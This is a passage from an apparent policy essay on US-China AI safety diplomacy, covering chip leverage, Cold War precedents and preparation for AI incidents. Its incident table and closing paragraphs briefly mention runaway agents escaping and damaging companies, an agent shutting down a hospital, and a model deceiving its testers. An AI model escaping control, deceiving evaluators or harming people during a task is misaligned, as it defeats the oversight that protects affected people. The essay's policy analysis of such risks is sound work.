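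There is a case for Washington to trade chips for safety commitments. Beijing wants chips, and Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset it more than almost anything except Taiwan. Washington already bargains over chips, as the understanding about minerals shows, and it sells China Nvidia's H200 under licence. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Trump's taste for deals may create unexpected openings. Washington could also attach conditions to a sale, such as devices that report where the chips are.

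The case against trading chips for safety promises is stronger at present. China could abandon its promises overnight and keep using the chips for years, and most safety promises are hard to check. More chips would also help China build the more capable models that the promises were about. Singer would reject any such exchange, as he says Washington rightly did in 2024. If Washington traded chips for precautions that China needs for its own security, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next one until Washington offered more. Even the most advanced chip on offer may not win much in return, since Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, according to The Straits Times.

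The two governments can leave chips out of the talks only while they are discussing notices, tests and declarations. A verified limit on training would have to specify how many chips each country may keep and where, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept those terms while Washington could still cut its chip supply.

### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants the dialogue to modestly constrain both countries' AI development, China's more than America's, but he doubts that the two governments are ready for this. At a panel reported by VOA, he said September's limited results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The Shenzhen meeting fits his view, since it produced no written commitment on AI beyond general support for cooperation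 and human control. However, political limits can change quickly. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta saw almost no support in Washington for formal talks, and four months later the White House announced them.

Supporters of modest agreements hope that each will make the next one easier. VOA quotes Melanie Sisson of Brookings as saying that even a modest deal could provide a foundation for later cooperation. The usual precedent is from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on 20 June to set up their hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles.

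The dates suggest that the hotline had little to do with the treaty. It began working on 30 August, after the signing, so using it could not have built trust. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a reason to want the hotline and the treaty. The two sides could not agree on inspections for underground tests, and they finished the treaty quickly once they left those tests out. At most, the hotline talks showed each side that the other was willing to conclude an agreement. The missile limits took another nine years, during which the Soviet Union built many more missiles.

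China's record with the United States is less encouraging. Beijing broke off military contacts in 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to the island, it cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change and illegal drugs. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, again over arms sales, eight months after they began. Because Beijing has suspended civilian cooperation as well as military talks, calling the AI dialogue a trade matter might not protect it in a crisis over Taiwan.

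But Beijing's suspension of the arms control talks did not prevent a new agreement. Four months later in Lima, Xi accepted the statement on human control of nuclear weapons. That statement did not lead directly to the next agreement, and nothing followed for 18 months, until alarm about Mythos spread.

These cases show that an early agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a later one, and that a bad enough quarrel can halt cooperation on almost any subject. They can't show that one agreement caused another, because nobody knows what would have happened without the first. The same fear may produce both, as it probably did in 1963. The suspensions also don't prove that the channels were useless, since crises might have gone worse without them.

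An AI channel could still make later agreements easier, even if it created no goodwill. To run it, each government would have to name an office and hire people who understand log files, and the two would have to agree on what an incident is. Later negotiators could use those people and definitions. The channel will have helped if the same specialists come to the next talks with an agreed list of terms, but not if new officials arrive each time and argue about what an incident is.

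### Preparing for a shock

Fear moved both governments to act after the missile crisis and again after Mythos. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives other examples of events that overturned American plans. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's intention to reduce the country's commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Biden's hope for stable relations with Moscow. After an AI disaster, measures that are politically impossible today could likewise become possible for a few weeks.

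RAND's paper on preparing for future cooperation with China starts from this kind of uncertainty. According to a summary on the discussion website Society Speaks (*Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security*, 2026), the paper argues that keeping options open for later engagement serves American interests, and it proposes five lines of effort. Officials can support such planning without agreeing now on whether to trust Beijing, as long as they accept that a president might one day want to act and would need something ready to sign. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends avoiding disaster and preserving leaders' options instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

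Officials who wanted to restrict China's access already had November's chip controls ready when the politics changed. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the government issued the rule within days. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", so the idea was older than the scandal. Nobody has announced a comparable draft for cooperation.

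Not every shock would help. The judgements below are guesses based on how the two governments have behaved so far.

| Incident | Likely effect on cooperation | What officials could have ready |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway agents damage companies in both countries, and the developer admits it | Strongly positive, because both have victims and neither government is to blame | A duty to report escapes and a deadline for stopping agents |
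| Criminals use a downloaded model to attack banks in both countries | Positive, though they may quarrel over whose model it was | A way to share patterns of misuse, and common tests of what models refuse |
| An American company's agent shuts down a Chinese hospital | Positive or negative, depending on how fast Washington explains it | A first notice, and an offer to review the incident together |
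| A laboratory finds that its model deceives testers, but nobody is hurt | Small, since Beijing might again call the danger academic | A test that Chinese engineers can repeat for themselves |
| One government blames the other for an AI-assisted attack | Negative | A military hotline |

An incident would do the most to build support for cooperation if it hurt both countries, if each could establish the cause within days, and if a specific measure could have prevented it. The attack on Hugging Face met only some of these conditions. OpenAI admitted responsibility, and better isolation or faster reporting might have contained the agents, but the main victim was American. If the agents had also entered a Chinese company's network, Beijing would have had its own evidence and its own reason to ask for a rule.

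A very large disaster might do less to encourage cooperation than a moderate one. If thousands of people died, leaders would be under pressure to punish someone before investigators knew the cause, and each government might seize control of its laboratories and keep everything secret. Officials would probably make more progress after an attack that closed banks for two days and killed nobody.

The United States could do much of the preparation without China's consent. American officials could draft an incident-reporting bill, decide which agency would answer Beijing, and write down what the government's testers may reveal. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that governments better protect model weights, which would make officials less nervous about admitting foreign experts. Beijing could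 decide in advance whether its cyberspace regulator or its security services would speak for it. Specialists from both countries could rehearse a hypothetical incident in unofficial talks, where nobody has to make a commitment. If the two governments began this work only after a disaster, they would probably finish long after their leaders had turned to other matters, judging by Asia Society's estimate of one or two years.
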